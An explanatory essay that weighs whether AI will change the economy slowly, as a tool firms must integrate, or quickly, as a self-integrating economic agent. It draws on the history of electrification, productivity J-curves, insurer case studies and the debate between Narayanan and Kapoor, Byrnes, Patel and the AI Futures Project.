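# Whether AI will change the economy slowly, as a tool people must integrate, or quickly, as an economic agent

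## What is being asked: two pictures of AI and three kinds of speed

People who study artificial intelligence (AI) disagree by decades about how soon it will change how much the world produces and who does the work. On one view, AI resembles electricity or the computer: firms, laws and habits have to change around it before it brings economic gains, and that takes a generation or so. On the other view, sufficiently capable AI would make most of these changes itself. It would take jobs, found firms and eventually trade largely with other AI, and the economy could look very different within years of its arrival.

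The disagreement about when AI will change the economy stems from a disagreement about what AI is. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) points out that economists have mostly studied AI as a tool that firms build into production. AI developers, however, increasingly aim to build systems that plan, buy and sell by themselves.

### One insurer, told twice

When a customer rings a car insurer's claims department after a crash, a clerk typically writes down what happened and somebody checks that the policy covers it. An adjuster, the employee who investigates claims, decides what the damage is worth, and then the insurer books a repair shop and pays.

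In the first picture, the department stays and AI has to fit into it. Travelers, a large American insurer, built a voice assistant on OpenAI's models that takes the customer's first report, answers questions about the policy and submits the claim. It began in eight states and went countrywide within two months. OpenAI, the vendor, reports that 85–90% of customers who use the assistant finish filing through it (OpenAI, 2026). That figure doesn't measure the cost of settling a claim, and people still handle the complicated ones.

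The Australian insurer Suncorp has tried to use AI in more of the claims process. According to iTnews' *Suncorp to have AI agents in insurance claims process*, its design uses AI to sort incoming reports, check coverage, send out repairers and calculate settlements, with about five agents in the first batch. But the order of the steps did not change, nobody had automated the whole process, and Suncorp had to build a central monitoring system before it could trust the AI.

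Only 38% of property and casualty insurers generate value at scale from AI in their core work, according to BCG's *The AI-First Property and Casualty Insurer*, which blames firms for adding AI to processes designed for people. BCG sells redesigns, which is a reason to be slightly skeptical of that explanation. But Kiplinger mentions obstacles familiar from any big computer project: scattered data in old systems, security, training and employees who don't want the change. Regulators in 12 US states are also piloting a tool for assessing insurers' AI, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Claims Lose the Paper Chase as AI Gets to Work*. Some gains come sooner (Allianz Partners cut claims processing from days to minutes and kept people in charge of the decisions), but on this picture the large savings come only after insurers redesign their processes.

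In the second picture, a new insurer opens with AI agents as all its claims staff, managers and underwriters (who decide which risks to accept and at what price). Many of its customers are also AI agents, buying cover for households or for other AI-run firms. Nobody has to retrain adjusters or rework a thirty-year-old database. When a storm brings in ten thousand claims overnight, the company runs more copies of the same agent. If it undercuts the older insurer, customers switch, and the older insurer's slow reorganisation stops mattering much.

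No insurer like that seems to exist yet. Corgi, an American company that insures start-ups, is a partial example. It began in 2024, became a licensed insurer in July 2025 and was valued at $1.3 billion by the following May, according to SiliconANGLE's *Corgi raises $160M at $1.3B valuation to expand AI-native insurance platform* (2026). It quotes in under ten minutes and usually binds a policy the same day, while older insurers often need two to four weeks. But Corgi says its human adjusters make every coverage and claims decision. So even a new company with no established routines to change has kept people in charge of paying claims, and it needed a regulator's permission to operate as an insurer.

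### From tool to economic agent

In this debate, a tool is software that does part of a job when a person uses it and leaves the rest to that person. An AI agent is a system that takes a goal from someone and carries out many steps towards it by itself. For example, a chatbot drafts a letter on request, while an agent can also find the file, log in to the customer database, fill in the form and send the letter, pausing for approval where its owner has told it to.

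An economic agent, by contrast, is a party that buys, sells, hires, invests and makes contracts on its own decision, for itself or for an owner. The two terms overlap only partly. An AI agent that repairs software all night, for example, buys and sells nothing. Hadfield and Koh quote an instruction from the AI executive Mustafa Suleyman to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months, which would require a system to be both. The system would have to pick suppliers, set prices, sign for deliveries and decide what to do when a product flops.

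AI can have many degrees of independence between a tool and an independent party. At the lowest degree, an insurance claims clerk uses software that summarises a file. With more independence, an agent does a whole job inside the firm. It takes the report of a claim, checks the cover, settles the claim, and answers to a human manager. With more independence still, an agent manages the firm for human owners, setting the premiums, hiring people or other agents, and sending the profit to the shareholders.

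At the far end of the spectrum, AI-run firms trade mainly with each other. For example, an insurer covers a robot factory, the factory supplies a data centre, and the data centre runs the insurer's agents. A parallel economy is a network like this that grows with little dependence on human firms and workers. The most extreme case is what the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra calls self-sufficient AI, which could keep itself going even if no humans were left.

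Some of these degrees also appear in OpenAI's own account of AI development, which has five stages, according to Hadfield and Koh. Systems at stage three act for a user over several days, and systems at stage five function as entire organisations. Stage five corresponds roughly to the agent that manages a firm. A parallel economy would lie beyond it.

What a system can do and what people allow it to decide both change along the scale, but not necessarily together. The pricing algorithms that entered German petrol retailing in 2017 can set prices but cannot run a petrol station. Corgi's agents read every claim as soon as it arrives but are not allowed to decide any of them. Much of the disagreement about speed is over whether ability or permission is now scarcer.

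A parallel economy could also grow without benefiting people. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Ely and Szentes in which AI can make either goods for humans or copies of itself. Some machines copy themselves faster than they should, and the market cannot reliably distinguish them from the others. In every stable outcome, the fast copiers take over and human consumption falls to zero. This is a theorem about what prices can fail to prevent under strong assumptions, not a forecast. It does show that economic growth need not make people richer once AI can buy what AI produces.

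### Three speeds

When people call AI's progress fast or slow, they may mean how quickly its capabilities improve, how quickly its use spreads, or how quickly output, jobs and incomes change. They routinely use evidence about one of these speeds as evidence about another.

For capabilities, the best-known measure comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR times skilled people on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and has AI agents attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve that relates an agent's chance of success to the time a person needed. The agent's "time horizon" is the task length at which the curve gives it a 50% chance of success. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimated that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year in early 2026, compared with roughly threefold before 2024, and predicted that growth would slow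 again in 2026 or 2027.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the measure's limits. Measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. An eight-hour horizon also doesn't mean that AI can do any eight-hour job, because the tasks are tidier than real work and the people timed on them were new to the problem, so they took longer than an experienced employee would.

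Use is a separate matter. Adoption is one person's or firm's decision to use a technology. Diffusion is its spread through an economy, including the changes this requires in firms, laws and habits. A speech from the Australian Treasury (2026) said that 800 million to one billion people use large language models, the systems behind chatbots, each week, and called diffusion on that scale unusual. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, would not call it diffusion. They argue that companies can put a new capability in front of hundreds of millions of people overnight, and that what matters is who uses it, for how long and for what. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of its users chose one on any given day. Both observations are right, but how people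 use the models is much better evidence of whether work has changed than how many people use them.

Two concepts explain why AI can be widely used before it has much economic effect. A general-purpose technology is useful in most industries and prompts further inventions in them. Electricity is the standard example, and it did little for productivity until factories were reconfigured to use it. Complementary investment is spending on the new processes, skills, data and buildings without which such a technology yields little. Suncorp's monitoring system is a small example. Firms usually have to make this investment before they see the benefit, so a firm can use AI heavily for a while without any gain showing in its accounts.

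Economists usually measure how fast output grows as an annual rate, and growth compounds. If output rises by a share *g* every year, it doubles after ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years, where ln is the natural logarithm. At 3% a year, close to the recent pace of the world economy, output doubles in about 23 years. At 10% it doubles in a little over seven years, and at 30% in about two years and eight months. After ten years, an economy growing at 3% is a third larger, while one growing at 30% is nearly fourteen times as large.

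A one-off gain is easy to confuse with a lasting rise in the growth rate. Suppose AI makes the whole economy 10% more productive over ten years. Annual growth rises from 3% to about 4% for those ten years, then falls back to 3%. That would be a big success by historical standards, but not explosive growth. Growth can stay at 30% only if something keeps multiplying, so the fastest forecasts depend on AI building more AI and robots building more robots.

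### What AI agents can do in late 2026

Agents can operate a computer much as an office worker does, and programming is their biggest use. The most detailed figures come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, which estimates how often agents finish tasks unaided for the company's own researchers. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Success also varied widely by the kind of work, at 79% for monitoring the training of a model and 25% for writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that work that looks complete can hide mistakes that take people a long time to fix.

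Whether 46% is a lot depends on the use. An employer who has to check everything may care more about how long a task an agent can finish 80% of the time. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates this as about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after an adjustment in the agents' favour, and nine minutes for Google.

Outside software, there is less evidence, but agents' performance is rising quickly. The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, an agent passes a project when human judges rate its work at least as good as the paid professional's. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that the best agent's pass rate rose from 2.5% to 16% in eight months. Brand and Burnham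 (2026) caution in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* that even a perfect score would not mean agents could automate a profession, because each project is clearly specified and self-contained.

The use of AI in AI research may also be making AI improve faster. METR spent August to October 2026 at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times, with about 80% of the speed-up due to the use of AI. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful, so outsiders must take much of the estimate on trust.

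### Where the positions part

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that human organisations set the pace at which AI changes the economy. They expect slow economic effects even if AI capabilities keep improving quickly, because they think the obstacles are mostly outside the technology. They grant that they are more likely to be wrong if AI starts to improve itself.

A second position holds that capable AI would integrate itself, in existing firms or new ones. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that the textbook words "labor" and "capital" mislead economists about this. In *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future AI*, he compares artificial general intelligence, AI that could do the whole range of human intellectual work, to a growing population. Newcomers add to both demand and production, and they can join the economy without anyone redesigning it first.

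The remaining position, which goes further, is that AIs and robots will form a separate economy. This economy would depend less and less on human firms, so it could outgrow them.

The disagreement depends partly on a few questions that evidence can help answer. Is AI little used today because firms are slow to adopt it, or because it can't yet do the work? Can an AI agent run a business, and will law and payment systems let it own property, sign contracts and make payments? Some tasks are bottlenecks, meaning that they limit total output because doing more of the other tasks can't make up for them. How much do these tasks slow growth when people still have to do them?

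## The case that human organisations set the pace

People who expect AI to change the economy slowly usually cite the electric motor, which worked for decades before it made factories much more productive. In *The Dynamo and the Computer*, the economic historian Paul David (1990) describes engineers who around 1900 foresaw what electricity would do to factories, shops and homes, though very little of it had happened yet. In 1899 electric motors accounted for less than 5% of the mechanical drive in American factories, and 3% of American homes had electric light. Both shares took roughly two decades to reach one half.

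### Rebuilding the factory around the motor

In a steam-powered factory, an engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the motion from the shafts to the machines. Owners who bought electric motors mostly kept the shafts but divided them into sections, each with a motor that drove a group of related machines. This "group drive" let a firm go electric without rebuilding its factory. But machines still had to stand where a shaft could reach them, in a building strong enough to hold the shafts up.

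David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, trace the big productivity gains to "unit drive", in which each machine has its own motor. With no shafts to support, a firm could put up a lighter, single-storey building and arrange its machines in the order that material passed through them, so material moved faster. The firm could also alter one department without stopping the others.

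All this required a new factory, though, and the old ones still worked. David and Wright argue that the slow start was mainly because replacing a serviceable plant was rarely profitable before the 1920s. Electricity was also expensive. Its price fell substantially only from about 1914–1917, as large regional power stations overtook the small generators inside factories. That shift depended on political changes that freed the power companies from regulation by individual towns. When firms built new plants in the 1920s, they could design them for unit drive. Electricity's share of factory power rose from just over 50% in 1919 to nearly 80% in 1929.

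The effect of electrification on productivity was delayed but large. Total factor productivity is the output that a firm or country gets from a given quantity of labour and capital together. In American manufacturing, it grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. Growth sped up in thirteen of the fourteen main groups of manufacturing industries, which suggests a common cause rather than a series of unrelated inventions. The industries that electrified furthest also tended to gain most in output per unit of capital.

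David and Wright think the surge came from electrification and a change in the labour market together. Mass immigration from Europe, more than a million people a year in the decade before 1914, stopped during the war, and Congress then closed it off by law. After 1920 the hourly industrial wage, relative to other prices, was 50–70% higher than a decade earlier, so employers had good reason to save labour and keep experienced workers. Because the surge depended partly on these conditions, we can't assume that AI will have the same delay of about four decades.

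The kind of obstacle that slowed the electric motor does carry over to AI. Old buildings that were still profitable, expensive power and cheap labour all delayed the motor's adoption, and a better motor would not have removed any of them. Suncorp's claims process, in which AI agents take over single steps in an unchanged order, looks a lot like group drive. But a motor could not design a new factory or raise the money to build it, and the two camps disagree about whether AI can do the equivalent.

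### How long technologies take to arrive

Economists have found long delays with other technologies too. Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that countries adopted them an average of 45 years after their invention.

Most countries have no record of when a technology arrived, so Comin and Hobijn inferred the date from the shape of its later growth. Use climbs steeply soon after a technology arrives and then flattens out. If one country's use is still climbing steeply when another's has flattened, it probably started later. For steam and motor ships, their 2008 draft gives starting dates of 1813 for the United States, 1868 for Argentina, 1901 for Japan and 1959 for Nigeria. They also found that the lag between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country has been shrinking for two centuries, since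 long before the computer. A technology invented ten years later than another reached countries 4.3 years faster.

*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, written by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo for the World Intellectual Property Organization, extended the exercise to 31 technologies. The average is 41 years, but the figures vary widely: 117 years for mechanical spindles, 49 for electricity, 39 for cars, 14 for personal computers, six for the internet and two for fourth-generation (4G) mobile networks. Some newer technologies have also been slow, with electric cars taking 37 years and solar power 56.

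These averages are weaker evidence for the slow view than they seem. The 45-year lag is a worldwide average in which rich countries are a minority, and rich countries usually adopt technologies much earlier. Extending Fink and colleagues' trend for rich countries to a technology invented in 2022, the year ChatGPT was released, gives an expected lag of about ten years. Their separate trend for inventions since 1990 gives a lag of about one year, though it is based on only 12 observations.

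How fast a technology seems to arrive also depends on what counts as arrival. For 4G, Fink and colleagues count the people whom a signal reaches, whether or not they use it. For electricity, the usual measure is how many kilowatt-hours a country produces. A phone company can cover a country in two years, but reorganising that country's firms around mobile internet takes longer, and the 4G figure doesn't measure it. Even after a technology arrives, developing countries use it only about 53% as intensively as rich ones on average. Chatbots have already arrived almost everywhere, so if AI changes the economy slowly, most of the delay will have to come after arrival, as it did in the factories with group drive.

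### Why measured productivity can fall first

The usual statistics include the cost of reorganising a firm but omit much of what the firm gets for it. In *The Productivity J-Curve*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) worked out how this affects productivity figures.

Statisticians can't observe productivity directly. They take the growth of output and subtract the part that additional capital and labour explain:

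*g*(A) = *g*(Y) − *s*(K) × *g*(K) − *s*(L) × *g*(L)

Here *g* is a growth rate, Y is output, K is capital, L is labour, and *s* is the share of output that pays for each input. The remainder, *g*(A), counts as growth in productivity. Suppose that a firm also makes know-how, in the form of new routines, usable data and trained staff. Know-how is an output in the year the firm makes it and an input in every later year the firm uses it, but the formula omits it both times. Omitting it from output makes productivity look too low, while omitting it from inputs makes productivity look too high. Syverson (2022) explains that the net error depends on timing. With a new general-purpose technology, firms make a lot of know-how before they use much of it.

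A hypothetical claims-handling company has 100 employees, each producing $100,000 worth of service a year, and labour is its only cost. In years 1 and 2 it moves ten people off claims to redesign the work around AI. They write down rules that used to be in people's heads, clean up the data and test the system. In year 3 they return to claims. The redesign has cost $2 million in labour and adds $600,000 a year in output, a 30% annual return.

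| Year | People on claims | People on redesign | Output counted | Know-how made, at cost | Counted output per employee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | $10.0m | 0 | $100,000 |
| 1 | 90 | 10 | $9.0m | $1.0m | $90,000 |
| 2 | 90 | 10 | $9.0m | $1.0m | $90,000 |
| 3 | 100 | 0 | $10.6m | 0 | $106,000 |

Measured productivity falls by 10% in year 1, stays there in year 2 and rises by almost 18% in year 3. If statisticians counted the know-how, productivity would be flat throughout. The company produces $10 million of output in each of the redesign years, most of it as claims work and the rest as know-how. In year 3 it produces $10.6 million, but it uses $600,000 worth of know-how as well as its 100 people, so output has grown exactly as much as inputs. If output in year 3 were $12 million instead, measured productivity would be 20% above its starting level, while the true gain would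 be about 13%. On a graph, the error in measured productivity dips below zero and then climbs above it, roughly in the shape of a J.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues used share prices to estimate the size of the error. When a firm's market value rose by more than its recorded investment, they treated the difference as know-how that investors valued but accountants didn't record. They estimated that American productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official figures, with more of the effect coming from software than hardware. The effect for AI was small but growing. These estimates are rough because share prices can also rise through monopoly power or optimism.

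The J-curve explains how a useful technology can look useless at first, but it doesn't help anyone identify such a technology early, because a failure would start in the same way. If the redesign in the example fails, the company has spent $2 million without gaining any know-how, and the fall in productivity was real.

American factories that used AI early seem to have suffered a real fall in productivity. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) combined US Census Bureau surveys of manufacturers for 2017 and 2021 with nearly a decade of performance records. This AI predated ChatGPT and included camera systems that spot defects in finished products. *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that only 22.8% of some 28,500 plants reported any use of it in 2021.

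Plants that used more AI were less productive at first. An increase of one standard deviation in McElheran and colleagues' index of AI use was associated with 1.33% lower total factor productivity. A second method, meant to isolate the causal effect, gave a loss of about 44%. That estimate applies only to businesses on the margin of adopting AI, and the researchers don't think it holds for firms that were already well prepared. They also found growing stocks of half-finished goods, more spending on robots and lower employment in the short term. They therefore attribute the loss to adjustment costs as well as the measurement error that the J-curve model describes.

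Older plants suffered most of the losses. About half of their productivity loss was associated with abandoning management routines that had worked well before. Early adopters that survived later grew faster, especially young firms. Among younger plants, a one-standard-deviation increase in AI use was associated with roughly 2% higher growth in output per worker between 2017 and 2021. McElheran told MIT Sloan that AI "isn't plug-and-play" and that adopting it causes the most friction in established firms.

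This is good evidence that reorganisation is slow and expensive, although the records end in 2022 and can't show when the average adopter came out ahead. But the finding about age is a problem for the slow view. If old routines cause much of the loss, new firms can avoid it, and the economy could change as they replace older firms, even if the older firms are slow to learn.

### Four stages from method to adaptation

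In April 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor applied this kind of history to AI in their essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They call AI "normal" to put it in a class with electricity and the internet, and they expect its effects to be profound and to take decades.

In a World Bank talk with the same title, Narayanan divides the path from the laboratory to the economy into four stages, with programming as one example. Researchers first develop a method, such as the large language model. Companies then turn it into a product, such as a code editor with AI. Early users find out what they can do with it, and some create simple apps. Finally, organisations and institutions adapt, and companies might eventually offer software that is different for every user.

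Narayanan and Kapoor see limits on speed at each stage. In research, scientists concentrate on popular ideas (most of the field neglected neural networks for decades), and some knowledge, such as whether a drug or an economic policy works, requires experiments on people. Products have to be reliable, which takes a long time to achieve where mistakes have serious consequences. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than twenty years because developers could not let large numbers of unreliable cars practise on public roads.

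At the third stage, users change their habits slowly but fairly predictably. Adaptation is much harder to predict, because it often requires many parties to act together. Air traffic control, for example, still uses mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks are obvious to everyone.

Much of their evidence on slow adoption comes from software that predicts what will happen to a person, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most of the about 50 uses they compiled relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods. They think safety is a major reason, since complex models can fail in ways that testing doesn't reveal. For example, the medical-records company Epic made a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

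In their September 2025 guide to the essay, published in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, they argue that because many of the obstacles lie outside the technology, improving an AI system's design won't remove them. Suppose, hypothetically, that developing a method takes three years, turning it into a product takes three, early use takes six and adaptation takes 18, for a total of 30. If AI made the first two stages instantaneous, 24 years would still remain.

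They add that the remaining obstacles may be hard to remove. Earlier software has already sped up the easy parts of the work, so AI often improves a part that wasn't the bottleneck. In legal services, where each side is trying to beat the other, better tools can simply escalate the contest.

The arithmetic works only if early use and adaptation continue at human speed. Here Narayanan and Kapoor are partly making a recommendation. They reject the idea that AI is an agent in determining its own future, and regard it as a tool that people can and should keep under control. In the guide they write that the limits on AI's power "are (and should be)" outside it, and they call their thesis as much a prescription as a prediction. This position is consistent, but it weakens the forecast, because firms may have a good reason to keep people in charge and still not do so, particularly if competitors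 that put AI in charge can offer lower prices.

### Forecasting contests and the evidence of 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained human forecasters on geopolitical events such as elections. That prediction has held so far, but only narrowly. AFP reported that AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, an open forecasting contest, in September 2026. But Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* shows a statistical tie between ten professionals and the ten best bots, whereas humans had a clear lead in spring 2025.

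Even a clear success for AI would not change Narayanan and Kapoor's minds about diffusion, because they treat it as a separate question from capability. Some people warmed to the normal-technology view after GPT-5 disappointed them in 2025, and Narayanan and Kapoor told them they had possibly misunderstood it. They are right to separate the two questions. But if no new model can count against their view, some other evidence must be able to. The obvious candidate is how long firms with very capable agents take to change the way they work.

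By May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan saw no reason to give up the economic argument. They were replying to *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, in which the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) examined whether AI is a normal technology. They report that Thompson agrees with them about the labour market, since American growth was ordinary and unemployment was below 5%. He is more worried than they are about misuse, and they grant that misuse doesn't have to spread as slowly as economic change, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to adopt AI.

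In the same month, they and three colleagues examined Google's report that a team of AI agents had built an operating system for $916.92. They criticised Google for not releasing the prompt, code or logs, and for not checking whether the agents had copied existing code. They still counted the project as part of the growing evidence that agents can work on certain tasks for very long periods with little or no human help.

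Both observations raise a question for the slow view. If an attacker can skip the slow stages to cause harm, perhaps an entrepreneur with a team of agents can skip them to make money. This is harder for the entrepreneur partly because a business needs customers, suppliers and permits, and an attacker doesn't. But the delay then depends on markets and law, which vary a great deal between industries. An online shop, for example, needs far fewer permits than a hospital.

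### The most aggressive adopters

The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems doing AI research lead to extreme capabilities within a few years. The group thinks Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the wrong users. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that hospitals and courts are among the most conservative adopters, and that the most aggressive adopters will determine the speed of change.

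Medicine is its main example. A hospital that wants a sepsis tool holds long meetings, pays millions of dollars, hires specialists to connect the tool to its other systems and trains its doctors. But a doctor who wants a second opinion can type a treatment plan into ChatGPT and ask what is missing. The group cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and one of its members, a doctor in the San Francisco area, finds that figure believable. Millions of workers have started to use AI this way, often against company policy. The group attributes this to language models being general enough, and similar enough to people, to fit into almost any job. A lawyer can consult one much as she would consult a paralegal.

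The group also doubts that hours of use are a good measure of how much AI matters. When the US government announced tariffs in April 2025, the rates matched those produced by a method that four popular AI models recommended to people who asked how to set tariffs. The government denied using AI. If an official had used it, one short session would have affected world trade.

The AI Futures Project doesn't think most firms matter much for its forecast. Its argument depends on three groups of users: the AI labs, governments (especially politicians and their staff) and armed forces. It starts with the labs, which are expert users and face little regulation, so they can use a new model for AI research almost immediately, and that research produces a better model. Once a lab has AI far more capable than people, it can use this AI against the remaining obstacles, for example by influencing bureaucracies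 to cut red tape. The Project says less about military use, but points to contracts worth $800 million that the US Defense Department signed with four AI companies in 2025.

Its reply on self-driving cars is its strongest argument against the claim about outside limits. A teenager learns to drive in a few months of irregular practice. If self-driving cars needed twenty years, that was partly because their software learned too little from each mile, which is a limitation of the software itself. Better AI would need fewer miles and so would run into the safety limit less often. This reasoning applies wherever the shortage is of data, but not to a planning dispute or a drug trial that has to wait five years to see whether patients survive.

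Narayanan and Kapoor did not reply point by point because they felt that the two sides were mostly talking past each other. They were also working with the *AI 2027* group on a joint statement of what both accept. Their guide does address the evidence on rapid use. Most American doctors use AI, according to a survey by the American Medical Association, but that includes software that transcribes dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. These figures are so far from the AI Futures Project's 76% that the two surveys can't be measuring the same thing. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to second opinions, but they expect malpractice law, professional codes and medical device regulation to keep most doctors from letting AI make the decision.

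They are also unimpressed that ChatGPT gained its first 100 million users in about two months. A year later it had apparently reached only 200 million, and two months is too short for the hard parts of diffusion even to begin. They concede that AI feels different from earlier technologies, and their explanation is plausible. In the 1990s, people typically heard about the internet, tried it at work or at a friend's house, and bought a computer once prices had fallen. With AI, everyone gets each new capability at once and has to decide immediately whether to use it. Most of the time people decide not to, but having to decide makes change feel fast.

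They also note that OpenAI sends engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere to help them integrate its models. OpenAI would have little reason to assign scarce staff to this work if the models could integrate themselves.

On economic output, Narayanan and Kapoor have the stronger argument. A doctor who checks treatment plans with a chatbot may well make fewer mistakes, but her hospital still has the same beds, nurses and operating theatres, and it treats about as many patients. Most of the AI Futures Project's examples likewise show AI influencing decisions, often important ones, inside organisations that produce roughly what they did before.

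Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is weaker when applied to the AI labs. If a few companies can use AI to make AI much better, slow adoption by hospitals and insurers hardly matters, and METR's estimate for Anthropic suggests that some of this is already happening. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that self-improvement would not remove the bottlenecks outside the labs. This is a good reply for AI that has to work through existing organisations, which most of their evidence is about, but it is much less convincing for AI that could run a new company, hire people where it needs them and choose the industries that require the fewest permits.

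The AI Futures Project says too little about how a very capable AI in a lab would go on to change the economy. It admits that industry faces higher barriers, especially where firms have to build robots and refit factories, and expects AI's intellectual and bureaucratic help to overcome them. That help probably would overcome some barriers, since a lot of delay is paperwork. But factory owners in 1910 kept their old buildings because those buildings still made money, not because they lacked advice. Anyone forecasting fast change has to explain why today's owners would tear down their buildings sooner, or why somebody else would build new ones.

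## The case that capable AI would integrate itself, in old firms or new ones

Byrnes expects sufficiently general AI to join the economy the way a skilled immigrant does, by asking around, noticing what the town is short of, and taking a job or opening a business. An electric motor, by contrast, did nothing until somebody found a place for it in a factory. When people say that new technologies take a long time to integrate into the economy, Byrnes asks how experienced and entrepreneurial immigrants manage it immediately, and argues that sufficiently general AI will be able to do the same things. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, quotes Byrnes's passage in full and builds his own argument on it.

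The comparison challenges the slow view's strongest argument, that firms need complementary investment. The claims company in the J-curve example had to take ten people off claims for two years to redesign its work. An experienced manager hired from a rival would do much of the redesign herself while she learned the job. If AI could do the same, the company would still need to reorganise, but it would no longer have to find people to do the redesign.

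Byrnes uses "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean a bundle of chips, algorithms, electricity and remotely operated robots that can do what ambitious adults do by themselves, such as founding and running companies, doing research, learning new skills and handling an unfamiliar robot after very little practice. In August 2025 he wrote that nothing like this existed yet. His argument is about how fast the economy would change once AGI arrived, and it doesn't predict when that will happen. Slow adoption of today's chatbots is therefore not evidence against his argument, just as a disappointing new model is not evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's.

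### Why "labour" and "capital" mislead

Economics textbooks divide the inputs to production into labour, which is people's work, and capital, which is mostly machines and buildings. Byrnes thinks these words attach many hidden assumptions to the superficial difference of whether the thing doing the work is made of flesh. Factories can make more machines, but someone has to use them, whereas people can find work for themselves but can't be manufactured. AGI would be manufactured and would also find work for itself.

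The word people use for AI affects how long they expect change to take. Those who think of it as capital look at the history of dynamos and computers to estimate how many years firms will need to learn to use it, while those who think of it as a new group of people ask how long newcomers need to find work.

It also affects what people expect to happen to prices. In *Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI* (January 2025), Byrnes compares two rules that economists have good historical reasons to believe. The first is that there is no fixed "lump" of labour. When a population grows, wages may dip for a while, but people find new productive things to do and labour keeps its value. The second is the experience curve, in which growing demand for a product leads manufacturers to expand, learn and do research, which makes the product cheaper. The first rule implies a high price for AGI, because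 there is always more valuable work for it to do, while the second implies a low price, because AGI is a manufactured good.

Suppose an hour of AGI's work sells for $30 and costs $1 in chips and electricity. Manufacturers can make a huge profit, so they build more chips, and the price falls to $5. At that price, a lot of work becomes worthwhile that nobody would have paid $30 an hour for, such as checking every invoice a firm has ever received. Entrepreneurs (some of them AGI) find this work, so demand grows and manufacturers build more chips again. For kettles, this process would stop once every kitchen had one, and for human workers it goes no faster than the population grows. Neither limit applies to AGI, so supply and demand both keep growing, and the price at any moment depends on which is growing faster. Byrnes concludes that the world economy would grow by much more than 100% a year.

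His conclusion assumes free markets, the rule of law and AI that doesn't seize power, all of which he considers highly dubious. It also requires AGI to do every kind of work that goes into making more AGI, including the physical work of building chip factories and power stations. Otherwise, the tasks it can't do will limit how fast more AGI can be made. Economists can also avoid the mistake he describes by modelling AI as extra workers. But he has a good reason to reject the comparison with electricity, since a dynamo couldn't reorganise a factory by itself.

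### An employee that a firm can copy

Patel thinks AGI would be easier to take on than a human employee. A new employee needs weeks or months to learn how a company works. An AI worker could read all the company's messages and files in minutes, and immediately pick up the skills the firm's other AI workers had learned.

Hiring is also risky. Patel compares it to a "lemons" market, where buyers can't easily tell good products from bad ones, as with used cars. If, say, one hire in five turns out badly and costs $50,000 to put right, a firm that hires 100 people should expect to lose $1 million. But a firm that has found one good AI worker can start another 99 copies. Companies hire people all the time despite the cost and risk, so Patel expects them to take on AI workers much faster.

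Copying an AI worker removes the risk that some hires will be worse than others, but every copy shares any weakness the vetting missed, so they can all make the same mistake at once. Twenty bad hires out of 100 people will usually be bad in different ways, and their colleagues will notice. A shared mistake matters more in deciding which insurance claims to pay than in drafting letters. A careful firm would probably introduce copies gradually, at least where mistakes are expensive, and so lose some of the speed Patel describes.

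Patel is sceptical about the near term. He argues, partly from AI companies' revenue, that people who blame slow diffusion for AI's limited use are making excuses for models that lack important abilities. The main one, he thinks, is learning on the job. He describes a dinner at which a biologist said part of her work was looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model to do that. Patel thinks this misses the point, because each laboratory prepares its slides differently and the biologist has many other small tasks of this kind. Building a separate training process for each task in each laboratory would not be worthwhile. By contrast, an employer can explain such a task to a person once and expect her to improve with practice.

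As further evidence, Patel cites the AI companies' spending on environments where models practice tasks such as using a web browser or building a financial model in Excel. He argues that the companies would have little need for these environments if they expected their models to learn on the job soon. In December 2025 he thought human-level learning on the job might take another five to ten years, and he expected AGI within a decade or two. He also expected on-the-job learning to arrive in stages, with rival companies copying each advance, so that no single company would dominate the market.

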